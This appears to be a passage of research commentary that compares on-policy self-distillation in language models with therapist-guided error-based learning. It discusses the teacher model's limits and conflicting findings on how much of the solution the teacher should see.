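On-policy self-distillation resembles error-based learning in that the learner makes its own mistakes, and a source with access to the answer responds to each one where it occurs. When errors are inserted artificially, the corrections don't match the learner's weaknesses in this way.

The therapists in Ownsworth and colleagues' cooking trial waited for people to notice a mistake, because noticing was the skill they wanted to teach. Self-distillation, in contrast, makes the wrong step less likely next time but gives the student no practice at finding or repairing it. This is closer to trial and error with an immediate correction at every step. Training that also removes words such as "wait" works against the goal of error-based learning.

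The therapist also knows things the patient doesn't, and can judge whether a departure from the recipe matters. The teacher model, by contrast, has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its prompt. Adhinarta and colleagues cite evidence that such a teacher can't consistently tell the student's right attempts from its wrong ones. If a model misunderstands a subject, it may misread the solution in the same way.

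A good therapist gives no more help than the learner needs, but it is unclear whether this principle applies to a model teaching itself. Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. Li and colleagues found the reverse on average, with a drop of 3.7 points for the answer alone and a gain of 0.9 for the full solution when training attempts were short. The two teams used different loss functions and attempt lengths, which may explain the conflict. The final answer alone also gives the teacher little help in correcting the step where the student went wrong, whereas a therapist who says "check the recipe" directs the learner to that step without revealing what to do.
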